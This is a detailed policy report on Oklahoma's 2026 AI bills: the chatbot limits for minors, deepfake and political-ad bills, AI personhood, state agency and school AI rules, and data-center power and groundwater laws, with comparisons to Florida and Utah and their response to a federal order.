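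SB 1521 alone might have allowed her to use the app, but Georgia's wording would require the operator to take reasonable measures against simulated romance and emotional dependence. A virtual boyfriend would have little to offer without those features, so the two bills might have had much the same effect on the most intense companion apps. They differed more on milder companions, such as a chatbot that acts as a friend and remembers a user's day, which HB 3544 would have banned for minors.

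### Madeline Mitchell's objections

The most detailed public criticism of HB 3544 came from Madeline Mitchell, an Oklahoma AI researcher. Oklahoma Business Voice, a site published by the State Chamber, a business association, summarizes her analysis in *Mitchell warns AI‑chatbot bills could disrupt Oklahoma business, raise legal risks* (2026). She praised SB 1521 for its mental-health safeguards and parental controls but objected to HB 3544, which she described as a ban on humanlike chatbots for minors with a requirement to certify users' ages.

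Mitchell worried that a ban on humanlike chatbots could accidentally cover mainstream software, because AI is now part of operating systems and everyday devices. A technical expert told her that compliance could be "completely impossible" for some companies. Those companies might block Oklahoma users or offer them fewer features.

This objection is strong against the earlier text but much weaker against the later one, which exempts general assistants, search engines and products not marketed mainly for companionship. Hamilton gave essentially this answer in the Senate committee, without naming Mitchell. He said the bill concerned companion chatbots, not the sort of AI someone might use to draft a question about legislation. The "core function" test could still cause arguments over products that combine companionship with other uses, such as a homework helper with a friendly persona.

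Mitchell also warned that the bill could violate the First Amendment and put users' privacy at risk. She noted that courts in several states had struck down similar age-verification laws. Anthony Hendricks, an attorney she interviewed, said that an Oklahoma law would have to be narrowly tailored to survive, because children and their parents both have protected speech rights. Narrowing the bill to companion chatbots helped with this problem, but refusing to allow parental consent made it worse, because the state would be overruling parents who had decided that a product was safe for their child. The sponsors did not really answer this objection in their reported remarks. In committee, Hamilton argued for the bill on grounds of safety and deterrence, comparing it to a lifeguard and saying that a law needs penalties to be effective.

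The sponsors made some concessions on privacy. Hamilton removed the photo-ID requirement from SB 1521, and the later HB 3544 required "reasonable steps" to exclude minors. A deployer would still need to estimate a user's age, and the more reliable methods tend to require more personal information.

Mitchell also worried about students' access to AI, which she called a "profound tool" for individualized education. She argued against a blanket ban for students in a state that ranks 50th nationally in education. By April, neither bill would have imposed such a ban. HB 3544 did not restrict general assistants, and Maynard said SB 1521 "does not prohibit them from being on those systems".

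Mitchell would have preferred one federal standard for children's safety to 50 state rules. A company operating nationwide would also find a single rule easier to follow. A U.S. Senate bill on the subject, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), had come out of committee by 11 May, after Oklahoma's legislature had finished its regular work. But in the spring of 2026, Oklahoma legislators had to choose between a state rule and a federal bill that might never pass.

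Voters were less united than their representatives. In March, a poll for Oklahoma Business Voice's *Oklahoma's AI moment* (2026) asked more than 350 likely voters about limits on chatbots that imitate human relationships and are accessible to minors. About 32% supported limits, 30% opposed them and 38% took neither side. The gap between support and opposition is too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. Yet the same voters ranked protecting children from harmful chatbots second among possible safeguards, behind keeping humans in charge of important decisions. Many may have supported the goal without having a view on these limits.

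### How both bills ended in the Senate

SB 1521 needed one more Senate vote to reach the governor, but it died because the Senate never acted on the House's version. A House committee had replaced the bill's text in April, so after the House passed it 90–0 on 28 April, it had to go back to the Senate, as LexBlog noted at the time. The Senate read the House's amendments on 29 April. LegiScan and PRIA list no action after that, including any vote on the amendments or request for a conference committee.

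Lack of time only partly explains why the Senate didn't vote on the House's amendments. The Senate had eight days before it ended regular work on 7 May, and it returned for a final sitting on 14 May. LegiScan lists a Senate staff analysis of the amendments dated 13 May, which staff may have prepared as a matter of routine or because someone still hoped for a vote. Another possible reason is that senators, who had voted 43–0 for their own text in March, disagreed over the House's changes.

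On 20 April, Hamilton replaced Seifried, the chair of the technology committee, as HB 3544's Senate author. The bill joined the General Order the next day, and BillTrack50 lists two amendments that Hamilton filed that day. Their labels match those of the amendments he used in March to replace SB 1521's text and restore its title. He was apparently preparing another rewrite, which suggests the wording was still unsettled a little over two weeks before the deadline.

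The Senate had until 7 May to vote on HB 3544 but never did. If it had passed the amended bill, the bill would have gone back to the House. Hamilton was by then the Senate author of both bills, and both were pending in the Senate. In the published accounts of the debates, neither he nor Maynard cited the December order as a reason for narrowing the bills or leaving them in the Senate.

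## January to May 2026: the bills on deepfakes, AI personhood and state agencies

Maynard's other two AI bills, on legal personhood and on state agencies, also passed the House and died in the Senate. Rep. Neil Hays's new deepfake bill never reached a vote of the full House, and two Senate bills, one on political ads and one on residents' rights, never left their first committee. Some of these bills placed no requirements on technology companies, so the federal government had even less reason to object to them than to the chatbot bills.

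### House Bill 3299: harmful deepfakes and political ads

Hays, a Checotah Republican, refiled his earlier deepfake bill as House Bill 3299, as he had promised in November 2025. The bill would have criminalized creating and distributing synthetic media depicting another person's name, image, voice or likeness without written consent, if the purpose was to cause emotional, financial, reputational or physical harm. It would also have required disclosure in political ads. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *AI Deepfake Bill Clears Criminal Judiciary Committee Unanimously* (2026) lists three levels of punishment.

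| Conduct | Offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful synthetic media without consent | Misdemeanor | One year in county jail, a $1,000 fine, or both |
| The same, with financial harm above $25,000, or with extortion, coercion or blackmail | Felony | Five years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both |
| Political ad without the required disclosure | Misdemeanor | One year in county jail or a $2,500 fine |

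Oklahoma's 2025 law already covered AI-made sexual images, and HB 3299 would have covered the other kinds of harmful fakes. Under the bill, forging a recording of a restaurant owner insulting her customers in order to ruin her would have been a misdemeanor, or a felony if she lost more than $25,000. Hays's 2024 bill, House Bill 3073, instead made a second offence a felony, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives.

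Hays said the new bill would not limit what people could create with AI, only stop them from weaponizing it, according to Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma continues to lack substantial guardrails for using generative AI*. The bill's wording mostly supports this claim. It would not have covered someone who made a fake and showed it to nobody, or someone who shared one as a joke and meant no harm. But because the offence was to "create and distribute", the bill, read literally, would also not have covered people who passed on somebody else's fake, even if they spread it much further than its maker did.

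The House announcement compared HB 3299 to Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects the voice and likeness of all individuals, not only minors or public figures. Hays described a person's name, image, likeness and voice as personal property, but the bill did not quite treat them that way. An owner can normally object to any unauthorized use of property, whereas under the bill a dealership that cloned a stranger's voice to sell cars would apparently have committed no crime if it intended no harm.

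The political section would have applied to anyone running a political ad containing digital or synthetic media. Advertising agencies would also have needed a signed statement from the ad's creator saying whether the ad contained any. Read literally, "digital" media covers almost every modern campaign ad. The Oklahoma Watch article on HPPR describes a narrower rule, for "digitally or synthetically altered images", but even that might include a brightened or cropped photograph. The section's reach would have depended largely on the bill's definitions and how prosecutors applied them.

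The two halves of the bill also overlapped awkwardly. If a campaign had made a video of its opponent embracing a politician he had never met, and clearly labelled it as AI-made, it would have satisfied the disclosure rule. But it could still have faced a charge under the first half, because the opponent had not consented in writing and the campaign meant to damage his reputation. The House announcement mentions no exception for labelled ads or for satire. Without one, the bill would have invited a First Amendment challenge, since political speech gets especially strong protection.

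FastDemocracy's *HB 3299* (2026) shows that two House committees rewrote and approved the bill, the first unanimously on 19 February and the second on 26 February. Bill Coleman, who had written the 2025 bill on campaign deepfakes, signed on as Senate author the same day as the second approval. The bill then went on the House floor agenda, 45th in line, but the House never heard it. Hays told Oklahoma Voice he had learned that it lacked the votes.

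This was a worse result than in 2024, when the House passed Hays's earlier bill and the Senate let it die. Trump's order came between the two attempts, so it could have made some House members more cautious. But Hays had also changed the felony test in the meantime, and the House passed all three of Maynard's AI bills in March, which doesn't fit well with a general fear of regulating AI. Objections to this particular bill, which included jail terms for people who make campaign ads, seem at least as likely an explanation.

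### Senate Bill 746: labels on political ads

Sen. Ally Seifried's Senate Bill 746 (SB 746) took a milder approach to campaign deepfakes. It would have required candidates, political parties and committees to disclose when a political ad used generative AI to portray real people in fabricated situations, The Frontier reported before the session. The notice would have had to be clearly visible in images and video, and audible in audio-only ads. Seifried compared it to the existing requirement that campaign ads and mailers disclose who paid for them.

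Candidates could have sued to stop the distribution of an ad that misrepresented their likeness, voice or actions, or to collect damages. The Frontier did not mention a jail term or fine. In a lawsuit, a judge might order an ad off the air before the election, while a criminal conviction would almost certainly come after it. But the candidate would have to pay a lawyer and act quickly, and judges are reluctant to block political speech before a full hearing.

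SB 746 was narrower than HB 3299 in two ways. It applied only to depictions of fabricated situations, so it probably would not have covered ordinary retouching. It also applied only to campaigns and political groups, which made it easier to defend but also easier to evade, since an individual could apparently have posted a fake image of a candidate on a personal account without labeling it.

The Frontier lists nine states that already required disclaimers on such ads, including Alabama, Florida and Utah, which Republicans also run. Texas prohibited some AI-made political media in the 30 days before an election, and Minnesota in the 90 days before, unless it met certain conditions. Some of the state laws had faced First Amendment lawsuits, in which platforms such as X argued that broad bans discourage protected speech. SB 746 probably had the best chance of Oklahoma's deepfake bills of surviving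 a court challenge, because a label interferes with speech less than a ban does.

The Frontier previewed SB 746 with the 2026 bills, but it was a year old. LegiScan dates its text to 15 January 2025 and its last recorded step to 4 February 2025, when it went to the Senate technology committee. Seifried chaired that committee, so she was unusually well placed to get her own bill a hearing. She may have preferred to back Coleman's similar bill, SB 894, which she joined as a coauthor on 10 February 2025, according to Open States. SB 746 had seen no recorded action for ten months when Trump signed the December order.

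### House Bill 3546: no legal personhood for AI

Maynard announced his three bills on 15 January 2026 in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026). "This is not anti-technology, it's pro people," he said. House Bill 3546 (HB 3546) would have prevented AI systems from gaining legal personhood, the status that allows an entity to hold rights and duties in its own name. Corporations have this status, so a company can own a building or sue a supplier.

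The bill also ruled out personhood for "environmental elements, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", according to BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026). It preserved personhood for cities, corporations, partnerships, nonprofits and other entities that the law recognized as persons before 1 November 2026, when the bill would have taken effect.

Maynard's reasons were partly religious and constitutional. He argued that people's rights come from their Creator, and that machines must never rise to the status of the people they serve. He also had more practical worries. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he said an AI system "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" and mentioned stories of people trying to marry AI companions. The Oklahoma Watch article gives the example of a spouse's right to file a joint tax return.

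HB 3546 would mainly have bound courts and state officials, by barring them from recognizing an AI system as a person. It imposed no duties on AI companies and carried no penalty. Its near-term effects would have been modest. A person could still have set up an ordinary company and let AI software run much of it, because the company would have been the legal person. And because the bill was an ordinary statute, a later legislature could have repealed it. The strongest practical argument for the bill is that if software cannot be a person, a business has more trouble claiming that the software, and not the business, is responsible for harm.

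The bill cleared two House committees 7–0 and 14–0 and passed the House 94–2 on 23 March, according to PRIA's *Technology; personhood; artificial intelligence; effective date* (2026). The two House votes against it are the only ones PRIA records against any of Maynard's three bills. The Senate technology committee approved it on 16 April, and it went on the General Order on 21 April.

HB 3546 was closer to passing at that point than HB 3544, Maynard's chatbot bill. The committee had struck HB 3544's title, but PRIA shows no Senate amendment to HB 3546 and no stricken title. If 25 senators had voted for HB 3546 without amending it, it would have gone straight to Governor Stitt. The Senate had until 7 May to vote but did not take it up. Unsettled wording may have hurt the chatbot bills, but it is a weaker explanation for HB 3546's failure. Trump's order doesn't explain the failure well either,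 because the bill placed no burden on the industry.

### House Bill 3545: how state agencies use AI

House Bill 3545 (HB 3545) was about the government's own conduct. As Maynard filed it, the bill restricted state agencies' use of AI for four purposes:

- manipulating people;
- unlawful discrimination through systems that automatically sort people into categories;
- real-time remote biometric surveillance in public places, such as cameras that identify passers-by by their faces;
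- deceptive or malicious deepfakes.

Agencies would also have needed a human to review certain AI recommendations. They would have had to report their use of AI to the Office of Management and Enterprise Services, the state's central administrative agency, which would have published a statewide report every year. If an agency used AI to flag benefit claims as possible fraud, for example, the review requirement could mean that an employee had to check the result before anyone lost a payment. The public report would let residents and legislators see that the agency was using such a system.

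Neither the House announcement nor The Frontier's preview mentions a fine or a right to sue. If the bill included neither, enforcement would have depended on the reports and on pressure from the legislature. That would be a weak sanction for something as serious as illegal surveillance, though other laws on discrimination and privacy would still have applied.

HB 3545 fitted with what Oklahoma's leaders already wanted, as Stitt's task force had favored oversight of state agencies' AI. It was also the bill that fell most clearly within the December order's exceptions, which included a state's own use of AI.

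HB 3545 was also the first of Maynard's three bills to pass the House, 96–0 on 11 March, as PRIA (2026) shows. Two Democrats, Rep. Arturo Alonso-Sandoval and Amanda Clinton, were coauthors. Despite the early vote, the bill went to the Senate technology committee on the same day as the other two, 1 April, which LegiList's *HB 3545* (2026) gives as the date of its last action. The committee approved the other two on 16 April, a week before its deadline for House bills, but there is no record that it ever voted on HB 3545.

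Oklahoma Watch reported that three of Maynard's bills passed the House, but Oklahoma Voice reported that he had two AI-related bills, HB 3544 and HB 3546, and that both passed the House. The bill histories support Oklahoma Watch, since each of the three has a recorded House vote in March. Oklahoma Voice may have missed HB 3545 because it was the only one that never reached the Senate's floor list.

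### Senate Bill 2085: a list of rights

Sen. Warren Hamilton's Senate Bill 2085 (SB 2085) was much more ambitious. It would have given Oklahomans rights concerning AI, including the right to know when they are interacting with it, to control their children's use of it, and to keep companies from exploiting their personal information or likeness. Oklahoma's failed AI Bill of Rights of 2024 had a similar aim. BillTrack50's *OK SB2085* (2026) lists the duties that the bill would have imposed on several groups to back these rights.

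| Who | What the bill required |
|---|---|
| State bodies | Not extend or renew contracts with certain companies, which BillTrack50's AI-written summary describes as AI firms under a foreign adversary's ownership or significant influence |
| Companion chatbot platforms | Keep minors off unless a parent consents, give parents certain controls, make disclosures and limit harmful material |
| Operators of other bots | Periodically remind users that they are not talking to a person |
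| AI companies | Not sell or disclose users' personal information, with exceptions such as data that no longer identifies anyone |
| Businesses using a person's AI-made likeness commercially | Get consent first, with some exceptions |

Violations of the rules on chatbots, bot notices and personal data would have counted as deceptive or unfair trade practices and carried civil penalties. The attorney general could have issued civil investigative demands, which force a company to hand over information before any lawsuit begins. Because the likeness rule required commercial use rather than intent to harm, it would have covered the car dealership with the cloned voice, which HB 3299 did not.

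Unlike HB 3544, SB 2085 would have left the decision about companion chatbots to parents, which would have answered the objection that the state was overruling families. Hamilton later presented HB 3544 in the Senate, so he was willing to sponsor either approach.

Hamilton was the bill's only sponsor. It went to the technology committee on 3 February 2026 and has no recorded action since. The same committee approved his narrower chatbot bill, SB 1521, on 19 February.

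SB 2085 is one of the 2026 bills more likely to have been hurt by the December order, because it would have regulated private AI companies and required them to make disclosures, and only some of its parts dealt with children or the state's own purchases. But it would have been hard to pass in any year, because it combined so many provisions. A senator who liked the limits on foreign contractors might object to the data rules, and one who wanted the chatbot rules could support SB 1521 instead. No recorded statement links its failure to the order.

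### The stalled bills

LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026) lists 18 Oklahoma bills in the 2026 session. One, Seifried's Senate Bill 1734 on AI in schools, became law. The table includes the other 17 and three that LegiList omits: House Bill 3299, Seifried's Senate Bill 885, and Senate Bill 2038 on health insurance. LegiPlex's *Oklahoma 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026) lists Senate Bill 2038.

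Nine of the 20 bills carried over from 2025. Some had been idle for most of a year before the order. For example, BillTrack50 lists nothing for Alonso-Sandoval's HB 1916 after its referral to the House Rules Committee in February 2025. Not every bill was an attempt at regulation. HB 1782 would have created a fund and an advisory council for AI education, and HB 3176 concerned a research hub for gas, AI and space.

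LegiList's label "in committee" is imprecise. It is also applied to HB 3546, which had reached the Senate's General Order, so a few of the other bills may also have left committee.

| Bill | Subject | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| HB 3299 | Harmful deepfakes and political ads | House floor agenda, after committee approval on 26 February 2026 |
| SB 746 | Disclosure in political ads | Senate technology committee, 4 February 2025 |
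| SB 894 | AI-made media and disclosures | Senate General Order, 4 March 2025 |
| HB 3544 | Chatbots and minors | Senate General Order, 21 April 2026 |
| SB 1521 | Chatbots and minors | Senate reads House amendments, 29 April 2026 |
| SB 885 | Chatbots and parental consent | Awaiting a Senate floor vote, February 2026 |
| HB 3545 | State agencies' use of AI | Senate technology committee, 1 April 2026 |
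| HB 3546 | Legal personhood | Senate General Order, 21 April 2026 |
| SB 2085 | Residents' rights and state contracts | Senate technology committee, 3 February 2026 |
| SB 2037 | Patients' consent to AI in mental health and medical care | In committee |
| SB 2038 | AI in health insurance decisions | Referral, 3 February 2026 |
| HB 3675 | AI in health insurance denials | In committee |
| HB 1915 | AI devices in health care | In committee |
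| HB 3959 | Personalized algorithmic pricing by food retailers | In committee |
| HB 2016 | Expert testimony on AI in court | In committee |
| HB 1899 | General AI framework | In committee |
| HB 1916 | Risk levels and banned uses | House Rules Committee, 4 February 2025 |
| HB 1917 | "Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025" | In committee |
| HB 1782 | AI education fund and advisory council | In committee |
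| HB 3176 | Gas, AI and space research hub | In committee |

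## What Oklahoma did enact in 2026

Governor Stitt approved at least four laws in 2026 that affect AI, but only Senate Bill 1734, on public schools, is mainly about AI. Oklahoma Watch, in an article published by HPPR, called that law "one of the only exceptions" to the state's lack of AI regulation. The other three concern personal data, electricity and groundwater.

| Law | Subject | Who must comply | Approved |
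|---|---|---|---|
| SB 546 | Personal data | Businesses that process it | 20 March |
| HB 2992 | Cost of supplying large electricity users | Power suppliers and large new data centers | 11 May |
| SB 1734 | AI in public schools | School districts | 12 May |
| SB 259 | Groundwater | Water permit holders, including data centers | Late May |

Oklahoma regulated how schools use AI, how businesses handle data, and how data centers get their power and water. The bills to regulate how chatbot companies treat minors or to punish people for making harmful deepfakes all failed. Still, three of the four laws that passed can impose costs on the technology industry.

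AI was a minor subject in the session. In August, committee staff of the Oklahoma Senate (2026) opened their overview with a summary that covered property taxes, Medicaid, the budget, children's literacy and home insurance, but not AI.

### Senate Bill 1734: AI in public schools

Sen. Ally Seifried's bill created the Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act. The Senate passed it 42–0, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Seifried Advances Bill Setting Guardrails for AI in Schools*. The House passed it on 6 May, and it took effect on 1 July.

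The final text, in the Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), starts from the principle that AI should "supplement educator-led instruction, not supplant it". No school has to use AI, but those that do must follow these rules:

- A teacher or other authorized employee must review what an AI tool produces before the school uses it in instruction, feedback, assessment or decisions.
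- AI must not be the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement, promotion, retention or other high-stakes decisions.
- Tools for students must suit their age and have a clearly defined educational purpose.
- Tools must comply with student privacy laws and meet security standards, and districts must take reasonable steps to limit the student data they share.

School employees also remain responsible for any decision that AI informs. If a program wrongly flagged a student's essay as machine-written, the principal could not suspend the student mainly because of that result, or shift responsibility for a suspension to the company that sold the program.

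The phrase "primary basis" allows AI to contribute to a grade. A teacher could let software suggest a score for each essay, then read the essays and decide. The law doesn't specify how closely the teacher has to read them, so it would be hard to catch someone who approved nearly every suggested score after a quick glance.

The review rule is harder to apply to a chatbot that tutors students, because it answers within seconds and a teacher with 25 students can't approve every answer before a student sees it. Read literally, the rule seems to prohibit live tutoring, yet the law clearly expects students to use AI tools that give them feedback. Schools might approve the tool in advance and check samples of its conversations, which would be a sensible way to supervise it but not quite what the text requires.

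#### What parents learn and what they can refuse

At least once a year, each district must send parents a written list of all the AI tools it uses. The list must include the vendors, the kinds of student data they collect, how far that data is shared, and the educational purpose of each tool. The text requires only a list for the district, so parents may not learn which tools their own child uses. HPPR's article described the requirement as notice of how AI is used in a child's classroom.

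Parents can opt a child out of student-facing AI tools at any time by writing to the school. The school can't penalize the child academically or withhold core lessons. Teachers can still use AI to plan the child's lessons or suggest grades, subject to the rules on human review.

Neither use had majority support in the March poll of voters by Oklahoma Business Voice. About 39% supported students using AI in class if the school approved it, a teacher supervised and parents were informed, while 28% opposed this. About 28% supported teachers using AI for planning, grading and administration, and about the same share opposed it. The opt-out lets parents refuse student use, which more voters supported, but not teacher use.

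#### Enforcement

The law sets no fine and gives parents no explicit right to sue. The State Board of Education may write implementing rules, and the State Department of Education must issue guidance, with no deadline for either. For now, a parent who thinks a school is breaking the law can opt out or complain to the district.

Local school boards have until the start of the 2027–28 school year to adopt AI policies. Each policy must comply with the state guidance and specify who approves AI tools, which uses the district allows and prohibits, and how it protects student data. The classroom rules took effect a year earlier, so a district can spend all of the 2026–27 school year without a local policy on how its teachers should follow them.

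SB 1734 was unlikely to provoke the federal government because it mostly governs what public schools do. The December order made exceptions for child safety and a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions gave much the same protection to HB 3545, Maynard's bill on state agencies, but it failed.

### Senate Bill 546: personal data

SB 546, by Sen. Brent Howard, an Altus Republican, is a general privacy law. It gives Oklahomans rights over their personal data and sets rules for businesses that process it. People can opt out of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behavior. Violations can bring a penalty of up to $7,500.

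Oklahoma Business Voice argued that many of the sharpest conflicts over AI are about what data companies collect, what they do with it and what consumers can control. On that view, SB 546 is an important AI law, even though it is not written as one. It could cover companies that use AI to sort customers by predicted behavior and chatbot companies that keep records about their users. But privacy rules do little about what a chatbot says to a lonely teenager, which was the main concern behind the bills by Hamilton and Maynard.

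SB 546 also counts against the theory that the December order deterred Oklahoma from regulating technology companies. Stitt approved it three months after Trump signed the order, and it applies to private businesses in a way that Maynard's bills on personhood and state agencies did not. It is only a partial counterexample, because the order targeted AI laws and most of SB 546 is not specific to AI.

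### House Bill 2992: who pays for the electricity

House Bill 2992 (HB 2992), by Republicans Rep. Brad Boles and Sen. Grant Green, is meant to keep households from paying for power plants built mainly to serve one very large data center. Utilities normally recover the cost of plants and lines through customers' rates, so households may pay for part of such a plant, and may pay even more if the data center later closes.

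The law covers "large load customers", which the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Data Center Customer Ratepayer Protection Act of 2026* (2026) defines as new data centers, cryptocurrency mines and AI computing facilities that contract to add at least 75 megawatts of demand after 1 July 2026. Seventy-five megawatts is enough to power tens of thousands of homes. A company can't avoid the threshold by splitting its project into two 40-megawatt buildings that share a grid connection, because their demand is counted together.

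Power suppliers must set separate terms and rates for these customers, with a ten-year term of service in most cases. According to the summary in BillTrack50's *OK HB2992* (2026), the customers must cover the costs they cause, including any that would go unrecovered if they left or cut their demand. If a data center closed after four years, the supplier should be able to charge the operator for the equipment built to serve it instead of passing the cost to other customers.

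How well this works will depend on how regulators and suppliers decide which costs a data center has caused. The cost of a power line built only for one data center is easy to assign, but the cost of a new plant that also serves a growing suburb is much harder. A small change in how the supplier divides that cost could change what households pay by millions of dollars.

The state's two largest utilities were already preparing special rates for large customers when Stitt signed HB 2992, according to KGOU's *Stitt signs bill to prevent higher utility costs from data centers* (2026). One of them, Public Service Company of Oklahoma, had filed its proposal with the Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities. The law therefore required something the utilities had begun on their own.

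#### Notice to neighbors

Developers of these facilities must also notify the Corporation Commission, the county commissioners and adjoining landowners within 60 days of buying land outside a municipality or industrial park. Developers who miss the deadline face a fine of $1,500 a day, according to *Ratepayer Protections Signed Into Law*. The notice gives neighbors time to organize before construction, but they may not hear about the project until two months after the sale.

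The commission's definition of a large load customer excludes a company that builds its own generation for a "behind-the-meter" project, meaning one that supplies the site directly. Read literally, the definition exempts such a company from both the cost rules and the notice rule. The exemption makes sense for the cost rules, because other customers aren't paying for the power plant, but less sense for the notice rule, since people living nearby may care even more about a data center that comes with one.

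Stitt seems to have liked the idea of companies supplying their own power. At a ceremonial signing in August, he praised "clear guardrails for large load customers to solve for their own power needs", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026).

#### How the bill got through

Most of the session's other data-center bills failed to leave committee, according to Foley & Lardner's *Proposed Legislation Pending in Oklahoma State Legislature Would Impact Responsibility for Payment* (2026). When the House passed HB 2992 by 92–2 on 23 March, Southwest Ledger's *House gives big support to data center bill* described it as the only remaining Oklahoma bill targeting data centers. Data-center bills, like those on chatbots and deepfakes, therefore had a high failure rate.

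The Senate unanimously passed HB 2992 with added requirements for transparency and community input, according to the Oklahoma Senate's *Senate Passes Data Center Ratepayer Protection Act with Added Transparency Requirements*. BillTrack50 lists a Senate floor amendment dated 27 April, followed by a conference committee report. Stitt approved the resulting bill on 11 May.

Hamilton's chatbot bill, SB 1521, needed a similar agreement at almost the same time, after the House returned it to the Senate with amendments on 29 April. The late date made this harder, but HB 2992 shows that legislators could still agree on a bill if they gave it priority.

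### Senate Bill 259: groundwater for cooling

Senate Bill 259 (SB 259) began as a bill on measuring groundwater use. Its House author, Carl Newton, had also backed the failed 2025 measure on campaign deepfakes. Brent Howard, who also authored the privacy law, carried the bill in the Senate. A House committee voted unanimously in April to add the data-center rules (Wheeler, 2026, *Oklahoma lawmakers add data center restrictions to groundwater metering measure*).

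Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. Closed-loop systems recirculate coolant instead and lose far less water. Rep. Nick Archer told the committee that the "scary water usage numbers" people hear about data centers come from traditional evaporative cooling.

SB 259 bars data centers from using groundwater in open-air evaporative cooling systems, or in other systems that let it evaporate without recirculating it. To get a groundwater permit, a data center must show that it will use a low-consumption cooling method, such as a closed loop or immersing the equipment in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity.

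The rest of the law applies more widely. Permit holders must report their water use to the Oklahoma Water Resources Board every year, and the board must write rules for checking the reports, investigating complaints of waste and penalizing overuse. The legislature gave the board $925,000 to carry out the law, which took effect on 1 November.

The cooling rule applies only to groundwater, so it apparently would not cover a data center that bought water from a city supplied by a reservoir. That may give developers a reason to look for surface water. Closed-loop cooling can use more electricity than evaporative cooling, which makes HB 2992's rules on power costs more important.

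In a letter on 21 May, the technology trade association NetChoice asked Stitt to veto SB 259. Its general counsel, Cleland (2026), supported the reporting rules in *Oklahoma SB 259 Veto Request* but called the cooling mandate a "blunt, statewide prohibition" and wanted the board to judge each project by local conditions. Rain and other sources add less than half an inch of water a year to parts of the Ogallala aquifer, but can add more than six inches to aquifers in eastern Oklahoma. Cleland also warned that a fixed rule could become outdated as cooling technology improves.

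Geography does matter, since saving groundwater is much less important where it is quickly replaced. But judging each project separately requires reliable figures on how much water people already use, and according to Cleland's own letter, SB 259's reporting rules would finally provide them. Until the board has those figures, a statewide rule is a reasonable precaution, though it may rule out some harmless projects.

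Cleland did not mention the December order, which would have been little help because one of its exceptions covered state rules on data-center infrastructure. Stitt approved SB 259 anyway. The Oklahoma House of Representatives dates the approval to 20 May, the day before NetChoice asked for the veto, but LegiList's *SB 259* (2026) gives 29 May, which fits better with the date of the letter.

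## How other states responded to the order in 2026

All the states faced the same threats of lawsuits and lost grants, so other legislatures' responses give some idea of how much the order mattered. The Oklahoma Watch article on HPPR groups Oklahoma with Florida and Utah as Republican-led states that "have held back". The article repeats much of the Associated Press's June survey of the states, which ABC News carried, but Oklahoma does not appear in that survey. The grouping fits Florida fairly well but fits Utah poorly, because Utah's legislature set aside one prominent AI bill, voted down another and passed a third that puts duties directly on AI companies.

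Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the AP that legislators across the country introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) also describes an upward trend. The order could still have had an effect, since members can file more bills while their leaders pass fewer. Louisiana legislators filed nearly 20 AI bills after Trump signed the order, then shelved at least a third of them.

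### Florida

Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis, a Republican, spent months urging the legislature to limit AI. Sen. Tom Leek, also a Republican, sponsored DeSantis's "AI Bill of Rights" as Senate Bill 482, the state's main AI bill. It would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and required bots to remind users that they are not human, according to Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*. Companies would have had 45 days to correct most violations before facing fines of $50,000.

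The bill also had rules on the use of people's likenesses, a right to know whether a political ad used AI, and a ban on government contracts with AI firms tied to countries such as China (Central Florida Public Media, *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’*, 2026). Hamilton's SB 2085 in Oklahoma had many of the same provisions and never left its first committee.

Florida's bill got further. The Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March, but none of the four House committees scheduled to consider the House version, HB 1395, took it up. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, said he and the White House agreed that the federal government should handle AI.

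The White House contacted Perez and his staff in February about opposing the bill, according to *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026). But a source close to the House leadership told Mitchell that Perez already opposed it because he thought Washington should lead. Perez told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that he had "massive concerns" about states' ability to deal with anything in technology.

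He had other reasons not to help. Caputo reported that relations between the two chambers were so tense that budget negotiations had hardly progressed, and described the AI bill as another casualty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had opposed the bill since January, arguing that it would burden companies without clearly making anyone safer.

DeSantis tried again by putting AI on the agenda of a special session in late April. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 28 April, but Perez refused to take it up. This time he objected on procedural grounds because nobody had filed a bill on the subject before the session began. DeSantis complained that not one House Republican "could even be bothered to file a bill". That was fair, since House members were responsible for the omission. Perez also cited Trump's order that day, according to *Profile in Courage*,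 an article in which the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised him for blocking the bill.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that Mitchell links to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Perez the week before. The endorsement came too late to explain his position, which he had stated publicly since at least March, although he may have valued the industry's goodwill before the endorsement.

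### Utah

Utah's House Bill 286, by Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia, would have required companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons or large cyberattacks, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Operators of chatbots with at least a million monthly users would have needed child protection plans if minors were likely to use the chatbots. The bill also covered incident reports and protected employees who reported violations. None of the Oklahoma chatbot bills included comparable requirements for model developers.

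A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286 in January. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its entire argument was one sentence calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo offered no legal objection and proposed no amendment.

The House never held a final vote on the bill. Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, moved to "circle" it, or set it aside on the floor. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places this a few days after the memo, but FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows the House circling the bill on 5 February, a week before the memo's date. The House may have circled it twice, or White House officials may have objected privately before writing the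 memo. The memo therefore better explains why the House never returned to the bill than why it first set the bill aside.

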